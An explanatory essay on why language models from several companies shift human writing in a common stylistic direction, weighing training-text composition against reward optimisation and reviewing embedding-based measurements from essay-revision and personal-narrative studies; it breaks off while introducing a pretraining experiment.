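# Why language model outputs shift in a consistent direction: training text, reward optimisation, or both

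## What is shifting, and which parts of training could shift it

Large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic move different writers' essays in the same direction when asked to revise them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found this with 86 student essays. The students' own revisions were smaller and varied in direction.

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. If the outputs of three companies' models shift in the same direction, the most likely cause is something their training has in common. The main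 candidates are the text that the models learn to imitate and the rewards that developers use to correct them afterwards.

### What "direction" means

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a text. The numbers come from a separate program trained to give similar lists to texts of similar meaning or style. If you read the numbers as coordinates, each text is a point, and similar texts lie close together.

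In an invented example with only two coordinates, a human draft lies at (2, 1) and the model's revision at (5, 5). Subtracting the draft from the revision gives the displacement, (3, 4), which can be drawn as an arrow from the draft to the revision. Another draft, on a different subject, lies at (7, 0) and its revision at (10, 4), so its displacement is also (3, 4). The two essays remain far apart, but the model changed both in the same way. The arrow's length measures how much a text changed, and its direction represents the kind of change. A shift is consistent when the displacements for many inputs point in nearly the same direction. If the model wrote a text from nothing, there is no draft, so the arrow can start at the average embedding of human texts instead.

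No single coordinate stands for formality or optimism, so researchers have to go back and read the texts, or count features such as pronouns, to find out what a direction means.

### The stages of training

Companies that sell language models rarely publish their full training recipes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the full recipe for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, along with the data and copies of the weights saved during training. Commercial recipes surely differ in detail, but the order of Olmo 3's training stages is typical.

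Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The training text in this case is 5.9 trillion tokens, made up of 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% program code, and small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia articles. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. This quantity is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. The resulting model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

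The Olmo developers chose these proportions rather than simply keeping those of the web. They trained many tiny models on different mixes and picked the mix they predicted would do best on a set of benchmark tasks. They also scored web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, and they repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. So pages that resemble a chatbot's answer probably carry extra weight from the start of training.

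Mid-training continues in the same way, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with adjustments that shrink towards the end. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that state-of-the-art systems use it widely. Olmo 3's mixture has 100 billion tokens. The sources that its developers label as synthetic, mostly meaning that language models wrote or rewrote them, add up to about 57% of the total. Roughly 6% of the mixture is instructions with answers, and another 8% is worked reasoning. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), making just 1% of the training samples instruction data already reduces how much instruction training a model needs later. The model that comes out of mid-training is called the base model. Recent base models have therefore learned partly from text written by other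 language models, although people often treat them as distilled from human writing alone.

Post-training is all the training after the base model, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the model on prompts, each paired with an answer that the developers want it to imitate, after which it reliably answers. SFT adjusts the model in the same way as before. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which ran these stages on a small model of the previous Olmo generation, lists the same loss for mid-training and SFT, except that SFT counts only the answer's tokens. Olmo 3's reasoning variant was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, and two models from other developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote a large part of the answers.

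Preference optimisation needs two answers to each prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common form, adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. A person does not have to choose the better answer. For 200,000 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues marked a large Qwen model's answer as better than a very small Qwen model's answer, without anyone comparing the two.

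In reinforcement learning (RL), developers supply only prompts, and the model writes several answers to each. A scorer grades the answers, and training makes those that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Olmo 3's reasoning variant was trained this way on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the mathematics and ran tests on the code, while another language model graded open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. Many other recipes use a reward model as the scorer, which developers train on human or AI comparisons to predict which answer would be preferred. Users interact with the model that RL produces.

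### Corpus composition and optimisation pressure

Corpus composition means the kinds and proportions of text that developers train a model to imitate, at any stage of training. Optimisation pressure means training that makes outputs more probable because they score well on a reward or win a comparison, rather than because they occur in text to be imitated. For example, a finished model might tend to end essays on a balanced note because its training text was full of balanced endings, which is an effect of composition, or because balanced endings won more comparisons, which is an effect of optimisation pressure.

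The line between pretraining and post-training does not separate training on text from training on reward, because SFT is part of post-training but works like pretraining. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) compares the objectives of SFT and RL. SFT raises the probability of a supplied reference answer, while RL raises the expected reward of answers that the model itself generates.

If researchers compare a base model with its finished version and find the shift only in the finished one, they can correctly attribute it to post-training. They have not shown that a reward caused it, because training on two million answers in the style of QwQ-32B might have produced the shift before any reward was used. To decide between these explanations, they would need at least a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from between SFT and preference optimisation.

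*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by whether the training text comes from outside or from the current model's own output. That division is useful for many purposes, but it doesn't separate the effects of training text from those of reward optimisation. SFT and DPO on stored pairs both use text from outside, but only DPO makes an answer more probable because it was preferred to another.

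An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows that the same answers can raise or lower a model's benchmark scores, depending on how training uses them. They started from a development model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Training it to imitate the large Qwen model's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while using those answers as the preferred half of DPO pairs raised it to 72.9. The benchmarks test things like mathematics, code and knowledge, not style, and the DPO run also used rejected answers, which the imitation run did not.

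Next-token training is also optimisation, since it reduces a loss by small steps, just as RL increases a reward by small steps. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the connection exact for a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward can then be written as the average, over the reference data, of a ratio $u$, which is the new model's probability for a text divided by the text's probability under the reference distribution. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$, replacing $u$ with $1 + \log u$ gives a lower bound on the expected reward, and maximising that bound is the same as doing SFT.

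The proof is correct, but its reward only scores outputs against the corpus, so it cannot favour anything that the reference answers do not contain. If all training counts as optimisation pressure, we cannot use the term to separate the effects of training text from those of reward optimisation. The narrower meaning covers only cases where something other than the text, such as a rater, judge or test, determines which outputs become more likely.

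Filtered data is harder to classify. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of +1. Developers can also generate many answers and train only on those that pass a test. Ettinger and colleagues did this with Python problems, using up to sixteen QwQ-32B answers per prompt. Under the definitions above, this counts as corpus composition because the model being trained only imitates the answers. But a score helped select those answers, and QwQ-32B had itself been trained with RL. A habit that one model learned from a reward can pass to another through the text it generates. A shift may therefore come from a model's training text even though a reward earlier in the process helped cause it.

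### The candidate answers

In a hypothetical experiment, developers train two versions of a model on ordinary text and two on text skewed towards some style. One version in each pair is also trained against a reward. The developers then measure how far each version's outputs move along the common direction. The table gives invented results for each possible explanation.

| Explanation | Neither | Skewed text only | Reward only | Both |
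|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both, adding up | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both, interacting | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Saying that the text contributes two fifths of the shift makes sense only if the effects of the two causes add without interacting. In the last row, 4 of the 9 units appear only when the skewed text and the reward are both present, and there is no correct way to divide those 4 between the two causes.

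Training text and reward optimisation could plausibly interact. RL works on answers that the model itself produces, so a reward for formal prose has little effect unless the training text has already made formal prose reasonably probable. Zhao and colleagues use the term "policy reshaping" for the usual effect of such training, which is to move probability among behaviours already within the model's reach. They allow that RL with stronger guidance can also bring new behaviours within reach.

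### Prompts and sampling

Some possible causes have nothing to do with the weights, and a comparison between training stages has to keep them constant.

One possible cause is the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's request and that the user often can't see. If several companies tell their models to be clear and balanced, that alone may shift their outputs in the same direction. With downloadable models, researchers can write the system prompt themselves or leave it empty, and keep it the same for every checkpoint. With a model that runs only on a company's servers, they can control what they send but usually can't verify that the company adds nothing.

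Sampling settings can also concentrate outputs on the model's most likely phrasings without any change in the weights. Temperature does this by raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $T = 0.5$, a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% becomes roughly 69% and 31%. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 95%. Ettinger and colleagues ran their chat evaluations of every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, but using the same settings is an imperfect control. They also observed that their DPO model had lower entropy than the SFT model, meaning that its probabilities were already concentrated on fewer tokens, so identical settings act on differently shaped distributions. It is safer to repeat a comparison at several temperatures, including 1 with top-p switched off, which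 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The wording of the request can also shift outputs in a consistent direction. Different editors asked to make forty essays sound more professional would probably change them in similar ways. To control for this, researchers can send each model the same request word for word, then change the request and check whether the direction stays the same. Abdulhai and colleagues used five kinds of request, and even those for minimal edits or grammar corrections produced large shifts. This control is harder to use with base models, which do not reliably follow instructions and may continue "revise this essay" with a second assignment. Researchers can instead show the base model a few drafts with their revisions and let it continue the pattern, but they must then give the finished model the same examples so that the prompt doesn't differ along with the training.

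## How a consistent shift is measured

Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of a text $x$. For a human draft $d_i$ and its revision $r_i$, the displacement is

$$\delta_i = e(r_i) - e(d_i),$$

and the mean displacement over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

The mean displacement gives the overall direction of the shift, but it doesn't show how many texts share that direction, because a few very long arrows can dominate it. To prevent this, we can scale every arrow to length 1 before averaging. The length of the resulting average is a score of agreement:

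$$R = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\delta_i}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

$R$ is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and near 0 if they scatter and cancel out. For $n$ random arrows, $R$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.11 for 86 essays but 0.58 for three.

Published work more often gives the average cosine. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, average it over all pairs of arrows between word embeddings. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, do the same for arrows that run from human passages to language-model versions with the same meaning. The average cosine $\bar c$ carries the same information as $R$, since

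$$\bar c = \frac{nR^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

For large $n$, $R$ is roughly the square root of $\bar c$, so an average cosine of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement of 0.5.

Neither score means much without a human comparison. If everyone who revises an essay makes it longer and tidier, a consistent shift in that direction is a feature of revision in general rather than of language models.

### The essay-revision study

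Abdulhai and colleagues had such a comparison for their 86 student essays. The essays come from a corpus of argumentative writing about self-driving cars, which Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues describe in *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022). University students drafted an opinion piece for a local newspaper, arguing for or against the technology. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The students did this in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't have used it.

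Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and the same expert comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku. Each draft therefore has one arrow to the student's own second draft and several to the models' versions. They asked the models for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar correction, a completion (which treats the text as a first paragraph) and an expansion, then repeated all five requests without the comments.

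Researchers embedded the drafts with two programs, MiniLM-L6-v2 and Gemini-004, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. In both plots, the arrows for the models' revisions are long and roughly parallel, and they end in a region with no human essays. For general revisions, gpt-5-mini moved the essays furthest and claude-haiku moved them least.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the request. The label "minimal" is misleading, because its prompt asks the model to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which lets it change every sentence. In the MiniLM space, without the expert's comments, this request moved the essays by 0.347 with gemini-2.5-flash and 0.240 with gpt-5-mini, while the request to revise for grammar moved them by only 0.039 and 0.051 respectively. In the Gemini-004 space, adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the grammar shift (from 0.013 to 0.042 with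 gpt-5-mini), probably because some of the comments were about content.

On average, grammar corrections move an essay several times less than a rewrite does, so the claim that even grammar corrections produce large shifts needs qualifying. They can still change what an individual essay argues. One student had concluded that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Asked only for a grammar edit, claude-haiku wrote that America is not ready *until* it can implement them efficiently and reap their advantages.

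Word counts confirm that the models replace much more of the text than the students do. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the word frequencies of each draft and its revision using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two texts use the same words equally often and reaches its maximum if they share no words. The students' revisions cluster between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by claude-haiku, which changed the least of the three models, average 0.476, and many by gpt-5-mini exceed 0.7. When the models were asked for minimal edits, the averages were between 0.57 and 0.62, so claude-haiku replaced more of the vocabulary than when it was asked for a general revision.

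Counting parts of speech partly shows what the common direction consists of. In general revisions, the models used 57–90% more adjectives than the drafts, 40–60% fewer pronouns, and 25–50% fewer determiners such as "the" and "this". The students rarely changed the share of any part of speech by more than 5%. A typical model revision is therefore less personal and more formal than the draft, but it also contains more emotional vocabulary, both positive (up 37–54%) and negative (up 24–38%).

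This is good evidence that the three models shift the essays in a similar way. It would be more precise if Abdulhai and colleagues had computed an agreement score as well as plotting the common direction.

The human comparison also has a problem, because each student revised one essay while each model revised all 86. A single human editor with strong habits might also push 86 essays in the same direction. That could explain the consistency of one model, but not why models from three companies share a direction. A useful comparison would have a few human editors each revise the whole set.

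All 86 essays share one topic, so part of the direction may be specific to self-driving cars. For instance, the models' revisions tended to favour the technology, which has no obvious equivalent in an essay about school uniforms. But the topic is unlikely to explain everything, because Huang and colleagues found that the mean displacement from human to model text pointed in a similar direction in all 14 of their datasets, which included ones on finance, medicine and fact-checking.

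Some retrievers, search programs that embed a query and many passages and return the passages that match best, favour text written by language models. To test whether the human-to-model direction carries over between datasets, Huang and colleagues estimated it from other datasets, removed it from the embeddings of the dataset under test, and measured the preference again. Across five retrievers, the average preference fell to between 10% and 67% of its original size. The method also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 tests in which a different model, Qwen3-32B, had written the passages. The direction would not have transferred this way if it were tied to one topic or one model.

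Abdulhai and colleagues tested only released models, all of which had been through post-training. They suggest that training on human feedback is responsible for the shift. A model that learns to please people in general, rather than a particular writer, may learn to write whatever persuades most readers, with more emotion and statistics. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, and they can't rule out the pretraining text as the cause without comparing these models with base models.

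### When people choose how much to use a model

The same researchers ran a randomised study in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 wrote without a model, and the other 55 could use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it (12 refused to generate any), and 27 relied on it heavily.

The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the control group's, while the light users' essays mixed with the control group's. Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns. The share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

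Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. Someone without a strong opinion about money might be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let the model write it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the main results compare only the 27 heavy users with the control group. There is also no human draft to subtract when the model has written most of an essay, so the study can show a difference between two groups of texts but not how each writer's essay shifted. I would therefore put more weight on the 86 revised essays.

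### The personal-narrative study

When researchers count features of style instead of computing embeddings, each coordinate is a named feature. Van Nuenen took this approach in *Voice Under Revision* (2026) with 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked for an improvement that preserves the meaning, another only for a rewrite, and the third for an improvement that preserves the author's voice and emotional tone.

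He measured 13 markers, including word length, comma frequency, contractions and first-person pronouns. Under the plain improvement prompt, all three models shifted each marker in the same direction as one another. If each model had moved each marker up or down at random, all three would agree on a given marker only one time in four. Several of the markers measure nearly the same thing, so they aren't 13 independent tests, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Averaged over the models, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

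The table gives the average size of the change across the 13 markers as Cohen's $d$, which is the change in a marker divided by its standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as large.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite only | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

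Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made almost no difference, so the models weren't just responding to a request for better prose. Asking them to preserve the author's voice cut the effect by 32%, but the markers still moved in the same direction in 85% of cases. The exceptions included contractions and sentence length, which reversed for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The voice prompt roughly halved the changes in emotion words and word length but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10–15%. Prompting apparently limits what a model adds more than what it removes.

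Sampling temperature doesn't explain the pattern either. Van Nuenen repeated the rewriting on a subset of 50 stories at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1, and the sizes of the changes across markers correlated above 0.96 between temperatures.

The ranking of the models depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 changed the markers least, but its rewrites became the most predictable to GPT-2, an older language model. Their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell by 23%, compared with 4.5% for Gemini's.

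To check that the rewrites kept the content of the stories, van Nuenen embedded both with a version of MiniLM. The average cosine between story and rewrite was 0.84–0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs of stories. The rewrites therefore stay close to their sources, but this doesn't rule out a consistent shift in meaning. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of $s$ corresponds to a displacement of length $\sqrt{2-2s}$, so a cosine of 0.90 still leaves a displacement of about 0.45, roughly a third of the distance of 1.25 between two unrelated stories. That is large enough to include a change in what a story implies.

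Like the essay study, this one doesn't identify a cause. Van Nuenen writes that his design can't separate the effects of pretraining data, instruction tuning, alignment procedures and system defaults.

### Translation and attraction

Two kinds of change can produce parallel arrows. A model might add the same thing to every text, which in geometry is called a translation. Or it might pull every text towards one point, such as the kind of essay it usually produces. Researchers use the word "mode" for a region where a model's outputs concentrate.

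Suppose three drafts lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their spread (the average distance from their common centre) is 1.31. A translating model adds (3, 3) to each draft. An attracting model moves each draft three quarters of the way to (4, 4), giving revisions at (3, 3), (3.5, 3) and (3, 3.5). Human writers make small edits of their own.

| Edits | Displacements | Agreement $R$ | Spread afterwards |
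|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | 1 | 1.31 |
| Attraction | (3, 3), (1.5, 3), (3, 1.5) | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Human | (0.3, 0), (−0.2, 0.2), (0, −0.3) | 0.14 | 1.07 |

Both models score far above the human writers, but in real, noisy data an agreement of 0.97 between the arrows would be indistinguishable from an agreement of 1. Comparing the spread before and after shows which kind of change occurred, because translation leaves it the same and attraction cuts it to a quarter.

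The attracting model's agreement score is so high because its target is far from all the drafts, which makes their shifts towards it nearly parallel. If the model pulled the drafts just as strongly towards their own centre, the spread would still fall to a quarter, but the agreement would be only 0.12. Convergence and a common direction of shift can therefore each occur without the other.

In general, an attracting model produces revisions at

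$$e(r_i) = e(d_i) + \lambda\,(a - e(d_i)),$$

where $a$ is the target and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The spread shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$. A translation combined with some shrinking has exactly this form too, so the useful question is how large $\lambda$ is.

Van Nuenen measured 58 features of style and found that Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals in 78% of them. The rewrites' average distance from the centre fell by 9%. Taken at face value, that puts $\lambda$ near 0.09, which is much closer to translation than to the strong attraction in the example. This is probably an underestimate, because a model also adds random variation that hides some of the shrinking. Still, the large shift in these stories can't have come mainly from a collapse onto a single style.

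The shift and the loss of spread can change separately. Prompting for the author's voice reduced Claude's average shift from 1.29 to 0.93 but increased its loss of spread from 9% to 16%. GPT-5.4's loss of spread stayed the same. An explanation of the common direction therefore doesn't necessarily explain the loss of spread. One possible explanation for that loss is raters' preference for familiar text.

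Van Nuenen sees further evidence of attraction to a common level in the contractions, which decreased in oral histories but increased slightly in the more formal recollections. In his supplementary results, however, GPT-5.4 also increased contractions in the Reddit posts, which already had the highest rate, whereas attraction to a common level should have lowered them.

He also tried to match each rewrite to its source by finding the nearest original in a space of style features. This succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites and under 2% of Claude's and Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Translation can cause matching to fail even if the texts haven't merged. In the example, the translated version of (0, 0) lies at (3, 3), closer to both of the other drafts than to its own. Subtracting the mean displacement before matching would correct for this.

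Fournier and colleagues suggest a related test, based on their study of arrows between words, such as those from countries to their capitals. If all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another, the arrows look parallel even when they connect France to Beijing and China to Paris. So they shuffle the pairs and check whether the true arrows agree better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling the pairs for the three drafts lowers the agreement from 1 to 0.90 for translation and from 0.97 to 0.92 for attraction. A high score can therefore reflect little more than human and model texts occupying different regions. If the model moved every draft to the same point, shuffling would make no difference.

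Another test is to have a model revise its own revision. A model that shifts every text by the same amount would move the text by (3, 3) again, while the model that pulls texts towards a fixed point would take a step only a quarter as long, because the first revision covered most of the distance. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models in this way to look for states the texts evolve towards. They found stronger attraction for toxicity than for length, so a model may pull some properties of a text towards a fixed level and barely pull others.

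### Measurement pitfalls

The essay study makes its plots with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The plots show the top two. If the set includes the models' revisions, and these lie far from the human drafts, the gap between the two groups may be the largest source of variation. One axis of the plot then runs along the shift. The models' arrows will look long and parallel, while human edits, which mostly run in other directions, will look shorter than they are.

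The distortion can be large. Suppose each of 86 arrows has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 2, and all the individual parts are at right angles to one another. The average cosine between the arrows is 0.2, and $R$ is 0.46. A plot that keeps the shared part and drops most of the individual parts would show 86 almost parallel arrows. Computing $R$ with all the coordinates and using the plot only as an illustration avoids this problem. It also helps to estimate the direction from half the essays and check whether the other half moved along it.

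Fitting PCA to the human texts alone is fairer to the human edits, but it can hide a real shift if the models move texts in a direction along which human texts hardly vary. The t-SNE plot in the study of 100 writers can show that texts cluster but not that they moved in the same direction, because t-SNE tries to keep neighbouring points together and doesn't preserve long distances or directions.

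Another problem is that embeddings tend to concentrate in a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly around zero, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*). For example, embeddings at (101, 100) and (100, 101) have a cosine above 0.999, but measured from (100, 100) they are at right angles. Comparing the embeddings of model outputs directly would therefore make almost any set of texts look aligned. Displacements avoid this because subtracting the draft's embedding removes whatever all the embeddings have in common.

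Even after subtraction, if a space varies mainly along a few axes, displacements will tend to lie along those axes, and comparing them with random directions makes chance agreement look more impressive than it is. Huang and colleagues address this by reversing each displacement with probability one half and recomputing the scores. This keeps the line each displacement lies along but removes any shared direction. If 86 displacements all lay along one line and each pointed either way at random, $R$ would exceed 0.21 about one time in twenty, whereas for random directions in several hundred dimensions it would almost always stay close to 0.11. The human-to-model direction passed this check in their data.

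Some of the scatter in the students' arrows may come from their being short, because the direction of a very small edit depends on one or two word choices. The models' grammar corrections are also small, so they would make a good comparison. If their arrows still point the same way, size doesn't explain the difference.

Finally, the length and layout of a text can affect its embedding. Models often add paragraphs, headings or bullet points, and many embedding programs ignore everything after a fixed number of tokens, so only the opening of a longer revision may be compared with its draft. Converting everything to plain text before embedding it removes differences in layout. To test the effect of length, Huang and colleagues lengthened the model-written passages while keeping their meaning. The retrievers trained on relevance judgements still preferred these passages, though the strength of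 the preference changed.

The "minimal edits" in the essay study were larger than their name suggests, but they help show how much of the shift comes from added length, because the prompts asked for a similar word count. With the expert's comments supplied, these edits moved the essays in the MiniLM space by 0.225 for claude-haiku, 0.312 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.294 for gpt-5-mini. Requests to expand the essays moved them by 0.199, 0.354 and 0.383 respectively. If the models kept roughly to the word count, added length can explain only a modest part of the shift for gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini, and none of it for claude-haiku.

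## How the mix of training text can produce a shift

A model trained only to imitate text can still write differently from any particular group of people, because its training text came from a different mix of writers. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, 30% of the texts in the corpus use a contraction. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the contraction, its average loss there is $-0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus.

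In an invented corpus, 60% of the words come from edited prose with 2 contractions per 1,000 words, 30% from forum posts with 15, and 10% from transcribed speech with 30. If a prompt gives no hint of the style that should follow, a model that has learned these frequencies will average

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 30 = 8.7$$

contractions per 1,000 words. For students who use 12, that is a shift of −3.3. If the developers raise edited prose to 80% and halve the other two sources, the average falls to 5.35 and the shift doubles to −6.65, although nobody has rewarded the model for formality.

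The same arithmetic works for embeddings. If source $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the corpus and its texts have the average embedding $\mu_k$, the displacement from a group of writers with average $\mu_g$ is

$$\Delta_g = \sum_k w_k\mu_k - \mu_g.$$

The sum is the same for every group, so all groups shift towards the same point. Groups on the same side of the corpus average shift in similar directions, while a group on the other side shifts the opposite way. If lawyers use one contraction per 1,000 words, the model's version of their text should contain more. Van Nuenen's results for contractions fit this only in part, because GPT-5.4 added even more contractions to the Reddit posts.

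Imitation should also preserve the variety of the corpus. The model in the example should write like a forum user about 30% of the time, not in a constant blend of styles. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) mentions the term "generative monoculture", which other researchers coined for outputs that are less varied than the training data. The corpus average can explain the direction of a shift, but the loss of variety needs another explanation, such as a low sampling temperature or post-training.

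### Why a long draft should shrink the shift

A prompt that contains some of a person's writing gives the model evidence about which source it is continuing. By Bayes' rule, after reading a text $x$ the weight of source $k$ becomes

$$w_k(x) = \frac{w_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)},$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of $x$ in that source. Take a simpler corpus with 80% edited prose and 20% forum posts, and a writer who writes like a forum user. If each of her sentences is twice as likely in a forum post as in edited prose, the weights change quickly.

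| Sentences of her draft in the prompt | Weight on forum posts | Expected contractions per 1,000 words | Shift from her own 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.6 | −10.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.5 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 12.4 | −2.6 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 14.9 | −0.1 |

Real sentences don't provide independent evidence, so a real model would adapt more slowly, but researchers could still test the prediction by giving a base model the first 50, 200 and 800 words of a human essay and comparing its continuation with the writer's own. The shift should shrink as the prefix grows. It should stay large for an open request, such as for an essay on whether money leads to happiness, because the request contains no information about the writer's style.

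In the essay-revision study, the models had each student's complete draft and still shifted it a long way. This seems to contradict the mixture account, which can explain the result only if the request also counts as evidence of what text comes next. A request for revision followed by a draft is rare on the ordinary web but common in instruction data, where the next text is a polished answer, often written by another language model. A model that imitates such answers will shift a draft of any length. A reward for polished answers would have the same effect, so revisions by finished models can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

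A few words can change which part of the corpus a base model imitates. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models complete sentences such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, Olmo 3 7B called time a thief in 85% of its completions and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. The added words are unrelated to rivers or thieves, but in a recent corpus they probably come before a chatbot's answer more often than before anything else.

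Fortier and colleagues conclude that the models learned these preferences in pretraining. Yet their preliminary analysis found that frequency in the pretraining corpus doesn't by itself predict which outputs converge, which counts against the simplest explanation, that models converge on whatever is most common in the corpus. A better test would count how often each metaphor follows a helpful-sounding opening, since a metaphor that is rare in the corpus as a whole can still be the most common one after such openings.

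### What skews the mix

Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* argues that models learn from written text and scripted film and television, but hardly at all from unscripted conversation, which makes up most human speech. The essay compares this with the record of ancient Rome. Cicero wrote about 10% of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of "republic", so readers may overestimate how much Romans in general cared about their republic.

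The essay is right that training text underrepresents conversation, but its evidence that this causes the style of chatbots is thin. It cites a University of Coruña study that found a narrower range of sentence lengths and a smaller vocabulary in machine-generated language than in human speech. That comparison mixes the difference between machines and humans with the difference between writing and speech, so human writing would be a fairer baseline. The essay also gives examples of ChatGPT replying to "I hate Beth!" with validation and an offer to listen, at a length nobody would use face to face, but instruction data or rewards could have produced those replies. Its prediction about tone is also unclear. It says that models learn from people at their cruellest online and that developers then train them to be agreeable, so both a rude chatbot and a polite one would fit.

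Developers add further skews when they filter text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed filters meant to remove harmful content from pretraining data, and found that the rule-based and classifier-based ones all removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Quality filters probably affect style more directly, especially when developers also repeat the best-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's developers did. If those pages made up 5% of a corpus and each then appeared seven times, their share would rise to 27%.

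The mix of languages in training text is another source of skew. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take their pretraining text. In August 2026, 36% of the pages with enough text to analyse were only in English, and another 25% mixed English with other languages. Most of the other 39% were split among all the remaining languages. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* points out that this disadvantages smaller languages and those that people speak more than they write. The same reasoning applies to regional varieties of English. Writing from a region with little text on the web will tend to be further from the corpus average, so it would have to change more to match it.

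Instruction data in mid-training may have an effect out of proportion to its size. It made up only about 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, but it could be most of the training text that follows a request, which is the relevant text when a user makes one. Fortier and colleagues found that Qwen3's metaphors converged with less prompting than those of the other base models, and they suggest that its pretraining data may have included more instruction-like text.

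### Experiments that change only the pretraining text

To show that text causes a shift, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, using about 20,000 GPU hours for each model.

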